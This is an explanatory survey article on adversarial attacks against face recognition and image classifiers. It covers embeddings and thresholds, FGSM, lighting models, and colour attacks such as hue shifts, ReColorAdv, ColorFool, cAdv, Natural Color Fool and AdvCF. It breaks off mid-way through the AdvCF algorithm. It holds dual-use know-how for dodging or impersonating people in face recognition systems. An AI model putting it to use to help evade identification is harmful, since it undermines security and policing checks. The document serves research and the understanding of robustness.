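# Adversarial relighting and colour-transform attacks on face recognition

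## How face recognition works, and what light and colour do to a face image

Face recognition software compares pictures of faces and scores how alike they are. Phones use it to unlock, border posts to check travellers against their passports, and police to try to identify unknown people. An adversarial attack deliberately changes the image, or the scene in front of the camera, to make the software give a wrong answer. Many such attacks add faint noise to the pixels or put a patterned object, such as spectacle frames, on the face. Adversarial relighting instead changes the direction and strength of the light on the face. A colour-transform attack changes the picture's colours by a rule, much as a photo filter does. In both cases, the attacker wants the picture to still look like an ordinary photograph.

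Lighting was a known problem in face recognition long before anyone thought of using it to attack these systems. In 1966 Bledsoe, Chan and Bisson listed "lighting intensity and angle" among the things that make the problem hard, along with head rotation, expression and ageing. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) still lists lighting among the variations between images of the same person that software has to disregard while distinguishing different people who look alike.

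### From photograph to embedding

*Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, divides face recognition into detection, feature extraction and comparison. Deployed systems usually have a few more parts. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds alignment, quality control and attack detection.

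Detection finds the face in the picture. Alignment then locates the eyes, nose and mouth, and rotates and scales the picture so that they always land in about the same place. The next stage receives a tight crop of the face, often only 112 by 112 pixels.

A quality check can stop a bad picture here and ask for another. It may measure exposure, among other things. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11*, Yang, Grother and colleagues (2025) test quality software on underexposed and overexposed faces, among many other defects, and warn that a fixed cut-off on such a measure could turn away people from some demographic groups more often than others. It is unclear how much these checks help. A study for the US Department of Homeland Security found little use for one such tool, OFIQ, in the department's own work, though it might help in choosing the best of several pictures, according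 to Biometric Update's *DHS study suggests OFIQ value extremely limited for its biometrics use cases*.

Anti-spoofing, also called presentation attack detection, checks that the face in front of the camera is live, not a print, a screen or a mask. Laboratories test it under separate standards. It does not cover every kind of attack. Grother distinguishes attacks made in front of a trusted camera from those in which someone feeds a doctored image into the data stream behind it.

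Next, a neural network turns the crop into an embedding, a list of numbers (commonly 512 in modern systems) used to compare faces. No single number stands for the nose or the eyebrows. According to Kim and colleagues, the network combines all the visible cues, which makes the embedding good at telling people apart but very hard to interpret.

Light matters because of how the network is trained. Engineers show it photographs of known people (the largest public set has 42 million pictures of 2 million people) and adjust it until pictures of the same person give embeddings that point in nearly the same direction. Current training methods scale every embedding to length 1, so that only its direction counts, and make the task deliberately harder. ArcFace, a widely used method, does this by adding a fixed margin *m* to the angle *θ* between an embedding and the direction that represents the right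 person, so it computes cos(*θ* + *m*) instead of cos *θ*. To score well, the network has to pack each person's embeddings closely together.

If the training pictures show a person in sunshine, lamplight and shade, the network learns to represent all three similarly. Training doesn't push it to do the same for lighting that is rare in the training set. *Adversarial Relighting Against Face Recognition* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) starts from this gap, which exists because no face dataset of limited size can cover all real-world lighting.

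### Scores, thresholds and errors

To compare two embeddings *a* and *b*, many systems compute their cosine similarity, a score from −1 to 1 for how closely they point the same way:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

An example with two numbers per embedding instead of 512 shows how lighting can push a score below the threshold. Suppose the system stores the embedding (0.6, 0.8) for a woman named Anna and declares a match when the similarity is 0.7 or above. A new picture of Anna gives (0.8, 0.6), so the similarity is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, a match. Another picture, taken in harsh light from one side, gives (1, 0). The similarity drops to 0.6, and the system fails to recognise Anna although her face has not changed. This error is called a false non-match. A stranger with the embedding (0.96, −0.28) has a similarity of about 0.35, so the system rejects the stranger. Lowering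 the threshold to 0.3 would let the system recognise Anna in the harsh light, but it would also make the system accept the stranger, an error called a false match.

The owner of every real system picks a tolerable false match rate, which is the share of comparisons between different people that score above the threshold, and accepts the false non-match rate that comes with it. The tolerable rate for a phone is very low, about one in a million for Face ID according to Apple.

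A score therefore means little without knowing which software produced it and what threshold applies. Grother compares two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2025 algorithm from the company Paravision gives 0.4118, which is a strong match on its scale. A 2014 algorithm from NEC gives a higher score, 0.562, but fails to match them.

The Anna example is verification, a one-to-one comparison against a claimed identity. Identification is a one-to-many search, in which the system compares a probe image, the photograph of an unknown person, with everybody in a database. False matches accumulate as the database grows. At a false match rate of one in a million per comparison, a search through 12 million faces would return about a dozen wrong people on average, if every comparison carried the same risk. A larger database also makes the right person harder to find. When Kim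 and colleagues added 10,000 strangers to the 202 people in a surveillance benchmark's database, the share of searches that ranked the right person first fell from 62.0 to 48.4 per cent.

Searches also differ in what they return. An automatic system reports only candidates who score above a threshold, so someone trying to hide needs to score below it. An investigator's system may, for example, return the eight best candidates however low they score and leave the judgement to a person. Someone trying to hide then stays off the list only if eight other people score higher.

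### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to make a model get it wrong. In the simplest notation, it is the original image plus a perturbation, *x*_adv = *x* + *δ*. In *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) distinguish two aims, dodging and impersonation. In dodging, the attacker lowers the similarity to a person's own stored picture so that the system doesn't recognise them. In impersonation, the attacker raises the similarity to another person's picture so that the system takes one person for the other. Impersonation is usually harder because the embedding has to move close to that of a particular person, while almost any large movement is enough for dodging.

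In a white-box attack, the attacker can see the model's internals. In a black-box attack, the attacker can see only its outputs, as is normal for an outsider attacking a commercial product. The outsider can submit many trial images and observe the outputs, or compute the attack on another model and hope it also works on the target, which is called transfer. Transfer happens often enough to be worth trying, probably because networks trained on similar faces for the same task come to rely on similar cues.

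The attacker also needs a limit on the change, because without one they could defeat any recogniser by turning the image into a black rectangle. The usual limit is a norm bound, which caps some measure of the size of *δ*. The most common measure is the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. If the cap *ε* is 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a pixel at 120 can end up anywhere between 112 and 128.

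The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) finds a perturbation within such a cap in one step. Let *s*(*x*) be the similarity between image *x* and a different, stored photograph of the same person. For a small change,

*s*(*x* + *δ*) ≈ *s*(*x*) + Σ *gᵢδᵢ*

where *gᵢ*, the gradient, is the rate at which the score rises as pixel value *i* rises. With white-box access, one pass backwards through the network gives every *gᵢ*. If no pixel value may move by more than *ε*, the sum falls furthest when each one moves by the full *ε* in the direction that lowers the score:

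*x*_adv = *x* − *ε* · sign(*g*)

The predicted drop is *ε* times the sum of all the |*gᵢ*|. A colour crop of 112 by 112 pixels has 37,632 values, so many changes too small to notice can add up to a large drop. For impersonation, the attacker compares the image with the target's photograph instead and changes the minus sign to a plus.

The approximation is accurate only near the starting image. The iterated form of FGSM therefore takes several smaller steps, computes a new gradient after each, and pulls back any pixel value that has gone past the cap. This takes longer but usually finds a stronger attack.

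A cap on pixel values works well for faint noise but poorly for changes in light. When a cloud covers the sun, most of the pixels on a face change by far more than 8, yet the image doesn't look forged. Relighting and colour attacks therefore tend to cap something else, such as the numbers that describe the light or the settings of a filter. These attacks can still use the same search method. Zhang and colleagues, for example, take ten signed-gradient steps over nine lighting numbers, instead of the tens of thousands of pixel values that ordinary FGSM changes.

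All this assumes that the attacker can edit the image file. A physical attack changes the scene instead, so its effect depends on how the camera captures and processes that scene. Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026), in *Face De-Identification*, list lens distortion, sensor noise, the reconstruction of colour from the sensor, white balance and compression as obstacles. Attacks designed without accounting for these are much less successful. White balance, the camera's automatic correction for the colour of the light, may undo part of a tint that the attacker adds.

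### Light on a matte face

A pixel is bright because the skin there is pale, or because a lot of light falls on it, or both. The Lambertian model, the standard simple account of a matte surface, writes this as a product:

I = R × f(N, L)

I is the image. R is the reflectance, the fraction of incoming light that each point on the surface reflects, measured separately for red, green and blue. N is the direction the surface faces at that point, L is the light, and f gives the shading, the amount of light that a surface facing that way receives. A perfectly matte surface scatters light equally in all directions, so the camera's position does not affect how bright it looks.

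For a single distant lamp, f is the lamp's strength times the cosine of the angle between the direction the surface faces and the direction to the lamp. A patch of forehead directly facing the lamp gets the full amount of light, a patch of cheek turned 60 degrees away gets half, and anything turned 90 degrees or more gets none.

Since the image records only the product of reflectance and shading, different combinations can give the same pixel. Reflectance 0.6 under shading 0.5 gives 0.3, and so does reflectance 0.3 under shading 1. Colour is ambiguous in the same way, so ruddy skin in white light and paler skin in reddish light can look identical. Software that separates reflectance from lighting has to guess from the rest of the picture. With an estimate of the surface directions and the old light, it can divide out the old shading and multiply in a new one, which is the step adversarial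 relighting builds on.

Real light comes from everywhere at once: lamps, windows, the sky, pale walls. A full description would need a brightness for every direction. Spherical harmonics make it shorter. They are a fixed family of patterns on a sphere, ordered from broad to fine, and any distribution of light is a weighted sum of them, rather as a sound is a sum of low and high tones. The broadest pattern is uniform light from all sides. Three more describe light that is stronger from one side than from the opposite one (left or right, above or below, front or back), and the next five describe slightly finer variation. That makes nine patterns, and the nine weights are the spherical harmonic coefficients. If the surface direction at a point is (*x*, *y*, *z*), the shading there is a weighted sum of these nine terms:

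1; *x*, *y*, *z*; *xy*, *xz*, *yz*, *x*² − *y*², 3*z*² − 1

Nine patterns are enough to approximate the shading because a matte surface blurs the light. Each point on the skin collects light from a whole hemisphere, weighted by the cosine of the angle between the light's direction and the surface normal, so fine detail such as the bars across a window averages out. The cosine weighting is itself a pattern on the sphere, and its share at each level of detail can be calculated. Measured by squared size, 37.5 per cent lies in the uniform pattern, 50 per cent in the next three, 11.7 per cent in the five after that and none in the level that follows. The first nine patterns therefore hold 99.2 per cent of the total.

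The nine numbers describe brightness only. Coloured light needs nine for each of red, green and blue.

Real faces differ from the model in several ways. The shading formula uses only the direction of the surface at each point, so it cannot produce cast shadows, such as the nose's shadow on the cheek. It also treats skin as matte, but skin is slightly oily and has highlights that move when the camera moves. The model assumes that the same light reaches every point, while a lamp close to the face lights the near cheek more strongly than the far one. A relit picture made from nine coefficients will therefore look softer than a photograph taken in hard light, and a real lamp will never quite reproduce the computed lighting.

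### Colours as numbers

Image files usually store colour as RGB, three numbers for red, green and blue. This suits screens but mixes brightness with colour, since dimming a picture changes all three numbers. HSV converts them into hue (the position on the colour wheel), saturation (how far the colour is from grey) and value (the size of the largest of the three numbers). A skin-like pixel with RGB values of 200, 150 and 120 has a hue of 22.5 degrees, a saturation of 0.40 and a value of 0.78. Halving all three RGB numbers leaves hue and saturation unchanged and lowers the value to 0.39.

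In both spaces, equal numerical steps can look quite unequal. Lab was designed to match human vision more closely. It has one axis for lightness, one from green to red and one from blue to yellow, and distances in it correspond roughly to the differences people see. An attacker can use these distances to limit the change a viewer sees while greatly changing the picture for the recognition system.

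A colour transform maps each colour in an image to another colour. The most familiar kind is the colour curve in photo software, a graph with a channel's old level along the bottom and its new level up the side. A straight diagonal leaves the image unchanged. Lifting the middle of the red curve and lowering the middle of the blue curve makes the image warmer, and a gentle S shape adds contrast.

Two pixels of the same colour always come out of such a curve with the same new colour, wherever in the picture they sit. A curve therefore cannot darken the left cheek and spare the right one if the two started alike. Relighting can, because shading depends on which way the skin faces. In exchange, the curve needs no estimate of the shape of the face. The two kinds of change overlap in one simple case: if the light on a matte face changes colour but keeps its arrangement in space, each channel is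 multiplied by a constant, and a colour curve can do the same. (Photo files complicate this a little, because cameras bend the brightness scale before saving, and twice the light does not give twice the stored number.)

### How well current systems cope with ordinary light

Leading systems seem to cope very well with changes in lighting, though the tests behind this do not isolate light. NIST runs the largest of these tests. *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026), a page by Neurotechnology, which competes in them, gives the standings on 19 October 2026, when NIST's table listed one algorithm from each of 451 developers.

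| Photographs compared | False match rate allowed | False non-match rate, best | False non-match rate, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshot with mugshot | 0.001% | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Visa photo with border photo | 0.0001% | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Border photo with border photo | 0.0001% | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photo with kiosk photo | 0.001% | 3.34% | 13.17% |

Border photographs lack the controlled light of mugshots. Officers take them in a hurry with webcams, and a bright background sometimes leaves the face underexposed. When both pictures come from the border, the best algorithm loses little accuracy, while the median one misses nearly one genuine pair in twenty. Light does not explain all of these errors, since the same pictures also have turned heads and cropped faces. Many kiosk pictures show people looking down.

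Searches in large databases look equally strong. Kim and colleagues cite a miss rate of 0.13 per cent for the best search of border photographs against 12.4 million visa photographs. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself among portraits of 12 million other people and searched with older and newer pictures, including one with a shadow on his face. In the 2026 version of the exercise, ten algorithms ranked him first with a high score. The exercise covers only one person, but the result is consistent with Grother's list of the causes of the remaining errors: very poor quality, long-term ageing, children and injury. Grother does not list light separately there, but does include it among the limits of the "capture envelope", the range of conditions within which face recognition can be expected to work.

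Outside that range, both kinds of error can become more common. Grother shows this for heads turned far to the side, and for images of only 32 by 24 pixels, which can give high scores between different people, so an unusual input is not always rejected.

Face recognition has nonetheless become better at handling changes in light. The Extended Yale B set has 2,414 pictures of 38 people under graded lighting. Three methods of an older type, trained only on naturally lit pictures, recognised about 29 to 37 per cent of the faces in the most extreme light, according to *Hybrid second-order gradient histogram based global low-rank sparse regression* (2025).

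Extreme light is still a problem for modern networks. In *EventFace*, Meng, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared normally lit pictures of 11 people with pictures of the same people in very dim light or light from the side. With an ordinary camera, the mean similarity was 0.27 for the same person and 0.14 for different people, and the two sets of scores overlapped heavily. With an event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of whole frames, and a network adapted to its output, the means were 0.51 and 0.15. Much of the trouble with the ordinary camera came from its sensor, which obscured the face with noise and underexposure before the image reached the network.

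None of these tests included a search for the worst lighting. A border photograph is taken in whatever light is in the hall that day. Even if the error rate averaged over millions of such pictures is low, a system may still fail to recognise a given face under particular lighting that is rare in practice.

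## Early colour attacks: shifted hues, colour functions and recoloured regions

Researchers first developed colour attacks on pictures of ordinary things such as frogs, ships and lorries. Between 2018 and 2022 they published several ways to recolour a photograph so that a classifier, a network that gives each picture one label from a fixed list, mislabels it.

Attacks that add faint noise try to make the altered picture indistinguishable from the original. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space*, point out that this is rarely necessary, because in practice people see the altered picture without the original to compare it with. The change can therefore be large, as long as the result looks like a normal photograph. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Adversarial Robustness Against Image Color Transformation within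 Parametric Filter Space* (2020), the researchers who introduced faint perturbations meant them only as a toy example that was easy to evaluate.

Defences gave researchers another reason to look beyond attacks that add fine noise. Many defences filter out such noise or train the network to ignore it, but a smooth colour change across the whole picture contains no fine noise to remove.

### Shifting every hue at once

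Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, start from the finding that people name objects by shape more than by colour. A blue frog is still a frog. Their attack converts the picture to HSV and changes hue and saturation while leaving value, and with it most of the visible structure, alone:

H′ = (H + δ_H) mod 1
S′ = S + δ_S, cut off at 0 and 1
V′ = V

All three channels run from 0 to 1 here, and "mod 1" means that a hue shifted past the end of the colour wheel wraps around to the start. Each of the two shifts is a single number applied to every pixel. The attack guesses them up to 1,000 times, taking the hue shift from anywhere on the wheel. The saturation shift starts at zero and may grow a little with each try, because very grey or very garish pictures look less natural. The attack is black-box because the attacker only needs to see the returned label.

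Hosseini and Poovendran tested a colour-shift attack on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes. With up to 1,000 tries per image, the attack cut the accuracy of VGG16, a standard network, from 93.6 to 5.7 per cent. The first try, a random hue shift with no change in saturation, fooled the network on just over 14 per cent of the images. A network trained to resist pixel noise did hardly better than VGG16, with its accuracy falling from 87.3 to 8.4 per cent.

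Because the attack adjusts only two numbers, it is hard to make a model give a particular wrong label. Hosseini and Poovendran succeeded 35.4 per cent of the time on VGG16, with only nine wrong labels possible. This suggests that, in face recognition, a plain hue shift would suit dodging better than impersonation.

The main weakness of hue shifts is that the pictures look unnatural. A shift that turns a red car blue also changes the colour of the sky behind it. Laidlaw and Feizi object to the green skies and purple fields of grass in *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019).

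### One function for all colours

Laidlaw and Feizi replaced the uniform shift with a flexible function. Their attack, ReColorAdv, maps each colour *c* to a new colour *f*(*c*), using the same *f* for every pixel. It can make reds lighter and greens yellower in the same image, but pixels that start with the same colour also end with the same colour.

The attack defines *f* by laying a three-dimensional grid over the colour space and picking a new colour for each grid point. A colour between grid points gets a weighted average of the new colours at the eight points around it. Laidlaw and Feizi did this in both RGB and CIELUV. In CIELUV, as in Lab, the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to people.

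Two restraints keep the change modest. No grid colour may move further than a fixed amount along any axis: 0.1 in RGB and 0.06 in CIELUV, with each axis scaled to run from 0 to 1. The attack also minimises a sum that includes a penalty for moving neighbouring grid colours differently:

L_adv(*f*, *x*) + λ Σⱼ Σₖ ‖(*f*(*g*ⱼ) − *g*ⱼ) − (*f*(*g*ₖ) − *g*ₖ)‖

The first term falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong label. In the second, *g*ⱼ is a grid colour, *g*ₖ runs over its neighbours, and λ, set to 0.05, sets the weight given to smoothness. Smoothness means that similar colours should change in similar ways, so if greens become lighter, yellow-greens should too. If the grid has too many steps along the brightness axis, the attack might turn the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple.

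On CIFAR-10, ReColorAdv reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-32 network from 92.2 per cent to 3.0 per cent in CIELUV and 5.9 per cent in RGB. Ordinary pixel noise with a cap of 8 reduced accuracy to zero, so the colour attack was slightly weaker on an undefended network. A network trained on pixel noise kept 50.6 per cent accuracy under ReColorAdv, far more than the similarly trained network kept under hue shifts, probably because ReColorAdv moves each colour only a short way, while a hue shift can move it to the opposite side of the colour wheel.

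Converting the images to grey didn't help. A network trained and tested on grey images fell from 88.3 to 4.1 per cent, because *f* can change brightness as well as hue, and the conversion preserves brightness.

Attackers can also combine colour changes with other attacks. For example, an attacker might darken a picture by 10 per cent and then raise one pixel by 8. The darkening lowers a pixel at 200 by 20, which exceeds the usual limit on noise, and raising a single pixel breaks the colour function's rule that equal colours stay equal. Laidlaw and Feizi prove that such combinations can produce images that neither attack can produce alone. A combination of recolouring, noise and slight spatial distortion reduced a network's accuracy to 3.6 per cent, even though the network had been trained against that same combination.

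ReColorAdv needs white-box access. Its colour function *f* is very flexible, because it is defined on a CIELUV grid of 16 × 32 × 32 points (16,384), while a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels. With so many grid points, the smoothness penalty does much to stop *f* from changing each shade in the picture separately.

### Recolouring by region

A viewer will accept a curtain in almost any colour but is quick to notice green skin. Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019), in *ColorFool*, built an attack on this difference. A segmentation network first labels the regions of the picture, and ColorFool treats four kinds as sensitive: people, vegetation, sky and water. It then leaves the lightness L alone and shifts the two colour axes of Lab:

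(L, a, b) → (L, a + α*N*ₐ, b + α*N*_b)

The shifts *N*ₐ and *N*_b are random, and α grows from near 0 to 1 over the permitted number of tries, so small changes are tried first. Walls, furniture and other non-sensitive regions can take a shift from the whole range. Vegetation must stay between green and yellow, and sky and water between green and blue. Regions labelled as a person do not change.

The attack uses only the classifier's outputs. Against ResNet50, another standard network, it succeeded on 97.5 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, 91.7 per cent of images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and 95.9 per cent of a set of private scenes. How well the altered images fooled a second network depended heavily on which network they were made for. ImageNet images made to fool ResNet50 also fooled the older and less accurate AlexNet 59.2 per cent of the time, while those made for AlexNet fooled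 ResNet50 only 11.4 per cent of the time.

ColorFool depends on accurate image segmentation. If the segmentation network mistakes an arm for furniture, the attack may turn the arm blue. The method also relies on four hand-picked categories, and its random search for colours can take many tries.

### Steering a network that colours grey pictures

Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, left the choice of plausible colours to a network that had learned to colour grey photographs. Their attack, cAdv, keeps only the lightness of the original and has the network colour it again. Such a network also accepts hints, which are true colours at a few marked spots. By adjusting the hints and their positions, the attack looks for a colouring that the classifier gets wrong:

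minimise *J*(*F*(*C*(X_L, X_ab, M)), *t*) over M and X_ab

X_L is the lightness, X_ab holds the colour hints, and M marks where they are. *C* is the colouring network, *F* is the classifier, and *J* is the classifier's error measured against *t*, the label the attacker wants. To preserve important colours, cAdv sorts the pixels into eight groups by colour and takes its hints from the groups where the colouring network's predictions are most certain.

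*Natural Color Fool* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared several colour attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures. With white-box access to the ResNet-18 network, cAdv made it mislabel every picture. Other classifiers mislabelled between 30 and 48 per cent of the same recoloured pictures.

cAdv sets no numerical limit on how far a colour can shift. The only constraint is what the colouring network has learned, which nobody can determine by inspecting its weights. Badly placed hints can distort the colours severely. The network also accepts only images of 224 by 224 pixels.

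### Borrowed palettes, and a comparison

Yuan and colleagues argue that the earlier attacks gave up too much freedom to keep their pictures natural, and that this is why they transfer poorly. Their own attack, Natural Color Fool, takes its colours from real photographs. For each of 150 kinds of region, such as car or mountain, it has a library of 20 palettes. It labels the regions of the picture, draws a palette for each, blends the palettes in proportion to the areas, and moves the picture towards the blend:

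*x*′ = *T*(*x* − μₓ) + μ_H

Here *x* is a pixel's colour as three numbers, μₓ is the picture's average colour and μ_H is the blend's average colour. The 3-by-3 matrix *T* stretches and rotates the picture's spread of colours to match the blend's. The attack draws 50 blends, keeps the one that works best on a model the attacker controls, and then adjusts the entries of *T* by up to 0.2. It runs this whole process ten times and keeps the best result.

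The table shows part of the comparison by Yuan and colleagues. Each attack had access to ResNet-18, and the other columns show how well it transferred to other networks. DeiT-S is a vision transformer, a newer type of network with a very different structure from ResNet-18.

| Attack | ResNet-18 (attacked) | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 11.4% | 7.5% | 5.8% |
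| Hue shift | 93.4% | 46.9% | 37.0% | 22.2% |
| ReColorAdv | 98.6% | 39.9% | 38.1% | 17.3% |
| cAdv | 100.0% | 40.8% | 41.2% | 30.4% |
| ColorFool | 93.0% | 27.8% | 22.9% | 9.2% |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.9% | 72.1% | 66.7% | 32.8% |

The first row shows how often these networks get pictures wrong without any attack, and the success rates include those errors. ColorFool's 9.2 per cent against DeiT-S is therefore only 3.4 points above the no-attack rate. Natural Color Fool transfers best in every column, although its lead over cAdv is small against DeiT-S.

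Yuan and colleagues also report that some filters meant to clean up attacked images made their attack more effective. In one test, a cleaning method called ComDefend raised the attack's success rate on VGG-19 from 57.7 to 73.5 per cent. But ComDefend also raised the error on untouched pictures from 11.4 to 28.2 per cent, a similar increase, so most of the apparent boost may come from damage that ComDefend does to any picture.

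Yuan and colleagues list the limited library as a weakness, since 20 palettes per class cannot cover all the colours an object may have. A second weakness, for portraits, is that a single matrix recolours the whole picture, so shifting the grass behind a person towards autumn colours also shifts the colour of the person's skin.

Later attacks use diffusion models, image generators that turn noise into a picture in many small steps. The attacker converts the photograph into the generator's internal representation, adjusts that representation until the classifier gets the image wrong, and regenerates the picture. The result can look very natural, but colours, textures and small shapes can all change together, so a colour rule can't describe the change. In a portrait, the attack could also alter the shape of the face, which recolouring doesn't affect.

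### Why faces leave less room

All of these attacks were designed for object or scene classifiers, and their success rates are weak evidence of how well they would work on face recognition. Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro (2020) point out in *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* that ImageNet has 130 labels for dog breeds alone, as well as near-synonyms such as "screen" and "television". An attack on such a classifier can therefore count as a success when it only changes the prediction from one terrier breed to another. Colour also helps identify many objects. A face recogniser has to place photographs of the same person close together even when different cameras and lighting change the skin's tint, so it may well have learned in training to disregard part of what these attacks change.

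People also readily notice unnatural skin colours. Rotating the hue by 180 degrees changes the skin-like pixel from the previous section from RGB (200, 150, 120) to (120, 170, 200), a pale blue. If viewers accepted skin hues up to 15 degrees either side of the original, they would accept only one random hue shift in twelve. ColorFool avoids this problem by never recolouring people, but a face recogniser works on a tight crop that is nearly all face, so ColorFool would have almost nothing to change.

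Ordinary photo filters seem to hide an attack better, because people post filtered portraits every day. *Effective Universal Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks using a MOE Approach* (2021) builds an attack from the filters in common phone apps, and argues that they are so widespread that viewers no longer notice them. Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro trained a network to mislead ImageNet classifiers by imitating familiar edits such as gamma correction, which brightens or darkens the midtones. The earlier version of the paper by Zhao and colleagues includes a variant that shifts images towards two Instagram styles, Nashville and Toaster. Its experiments cover image classification, region labelling and aesthetic scoring.

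The number of wrong labels in such tests cannot be used to calculate how many faces a recognition system would fail to match. A direct test would compare a filtered portrait with a separate, unfiltered photograph of the same person, and count how often the similarity falls below a threshold set for a stated false match rate. It would also need to report how often matching fails without the filter, for the same reason that the first row of the table above matters.

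### Which colour changes does a model withstand?

An engineer can measure how error grows with pixel noise by raising the cap *ε* a little, attacking again and recording the error. To do the same for colour, the engineer needs a few numbers that fully describe the colour change, and limits on those same numbers. Zhao and colleagues call this an explicit space. They argue that ReColorAdv and cAdv lack one, mainly because these attacks set their parameters in one space and their limits in another.

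The charge is only partly fair to ReColorAdv. Laidlaw and Feizi cap the change to each grid colour, which is a parameter of the attack, and averaging between grid points keeps the change to every other colour within the same cap. The main problem is the smoothness term, which penalises unevenness in the colour function but sets no limit on it. The unevenness of the final function therefore depends on the picture and on how hard the classifier is to fool, so nobody can list in advance the functions the attack might use.

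The search spaces of the other attacks are even harder to map. The parameters of cAdv are hints to a network, and nothing limits the colours it produces. ColorFool has limits in Lab, but they change with the segmentation of each picture. Natural Color Fool limits the fine-tuning of its matrix, but each run explores only ten small neighbourhoods around randomly drawn palettes. The hue shift comes closest to an explicit space because a researcher could try every combination of its two numbers on a grid, though most of the resulting pictures would not pass for ordinary photographs.

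This makes a failed attack difficult to interpret. The model may withstand the colour change, or the search may have missed a change that works, which would make the model seem safer than it is. Zhao and colleagues designed their attack, Adversarial Color Filter (AdvCF), to avoid this problem by directly limiting the numbers that define a colour curve.

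## Adversarial Color Filter: an attack defined by the parameters of a colour curve

AdvCF recolours a photograph with three curves, one each for red, green and blue, and searches for curves that make a network mislabel the result. Zhao and colleagues set fixed limits on the numbers that define the curves, and all the curves within those limits make up the attack's explicit colour filter space.

### The curve

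The curve comes from *Exposure* (2017), a system that learns to retouch photographs. Its designers wanted edits that people could understand and that would work at any image size. They also needed formulas for how the output changes when a setting changes slightly, because neural networks learn from such calculations. They therefore replaced the smooth curve used in photo software with straight segments joined end to end.

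The input levels run from 0 to 1 and divide into *K* pieces of equal width. Each piece has one positive parameter, *θₖ*, which sets how much the curve rises there compared with the other pieces. A pixel value *x* that lies in piece *k* becomes

F(*x*) = (*θ*₁ + … + *θ*ₖ₋₁) / *S* + (*K*·*x* − (*k* − 1)) · *θₖ* / *S*, where *S* = *θ*₁ + … + *θ*_K

The first term adds up the rises of all the pieces below *x*. In the second term, the bracket grows from 0 to 1 as *x* crosses the piece that contains it, so the term adds that fraction of the piece's rise. Dividing by *S* makes the rises add up to 1, so 0 stays at 0 and 1 stays at 1.

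Here is a curve with *K* = 4 and the parameters 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, which add up to 2:

| Piece | Input levels | Parameter | Share of the total | Output levels | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 to 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 to 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.75 to 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 2 |

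A pixel value of 0.6 lies in the third piece. The two pieces below it contribute 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25. The value is 4 × 0.6 − 2 = 0.4 of the way across its piece, which adds 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, so the new value is 0.35. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, the pixel drops from 153 to 89. This curve darkens the midtones and increases contrast in the brightest areas.

If all the parameters are equal, every piece rises by 1/*K* over a width of 1/*K*, and the curve is a straight diagonal that leaves the image unchanged. AdvCF starts from this curve, with every parameter set to 1/*K*.

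### How far the curve can bend

Each parameter must stay between 1/*K* and *ε*/*K*, and the attack starts with every parameter at the lower limit. It can still flatten one piece of the curve by raising the parameters of the others, because only the ratios between parameters matter. Doubling all the parameters, for example, also doubles *S* and leaves the curve unchanged.

The slope within piece *k* is *K* · *θₖ* / *S*. It is greatest when that piece's parameter is at the upper limit and all the others are at the lower one:

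steepest slope = *Kε* / (*ε* + *K* − 1)

It is smallest in the opposite case:

flattest slope = *K* / (1 + *ε*(*K* − 1))

Zhao and colleagues mostly use *K* = 64 and *ε* = 16. The steepest possible slope is then 1,024/79, or about 13, and the flattest is 64/1,009, or about 0.06. Within a single curve, no piece can be more than 16 times as steep as another.

No parameter can reach zero, so every piece of the curve slopes upward, and the pieces join without jumps. A higher input level therefore always gives a higher output level. If one pixel has more red than another before the attack, it still has more red afterwards, unless rounding makes the two equal. With 64 pieces, each piece covers four of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file, and after rounding, a nearly flat piece can map all four to the same level. The curves preserve order only within a channel. Red and blue have separate curves,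 so a pixel with more red than blue can end up with more blue than red.

The limits still allow large changes. The attack darkens a value as much as possible by giving every piece below it the lowest parameter and every piece above it the highest. With *ε* = 16, this lowers a value of 0.8 to about 0.2, the largest drop the limits allow. In the November 2020 version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues report that the largest change to any pixel value averaged about 90 out of 255, compared with a cap of 8 in common tests with pixel noise.

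Photographers seldom need such curves. According to *Exposure*, eight pieces are enough for typical professional edits because their curves stay close to the diagonal. In the picture that shows how readable their curves are, Zhao and colleagues use eight pieces and *ε* = 4, which limit the slope to between about 0.28 and 2.9. With 64 pieces, a very steep piece can sit next to a nearly flat one, and the curve may become too jagged to draw by hand, although photo software could still apply it. AdvCF permits such unevenness up to a stated limit, while ReColorAdv discourages it with a penalty of no fixed size.

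### The algorithm, step by step

AdvCF needs white-box access. Against an object classifier, it works as follows:

1. It filters the picture with the current curves, which at the start change nothing, and computes the classifier's raw score for each label. The loss is the score of the correct label minus the highest score among the wrong ones. If "frog" scores 9.1 and the runner-up, "lizard", scores 7.4, the loss is 1.7. It falls below zero once a wrong label is ahead.
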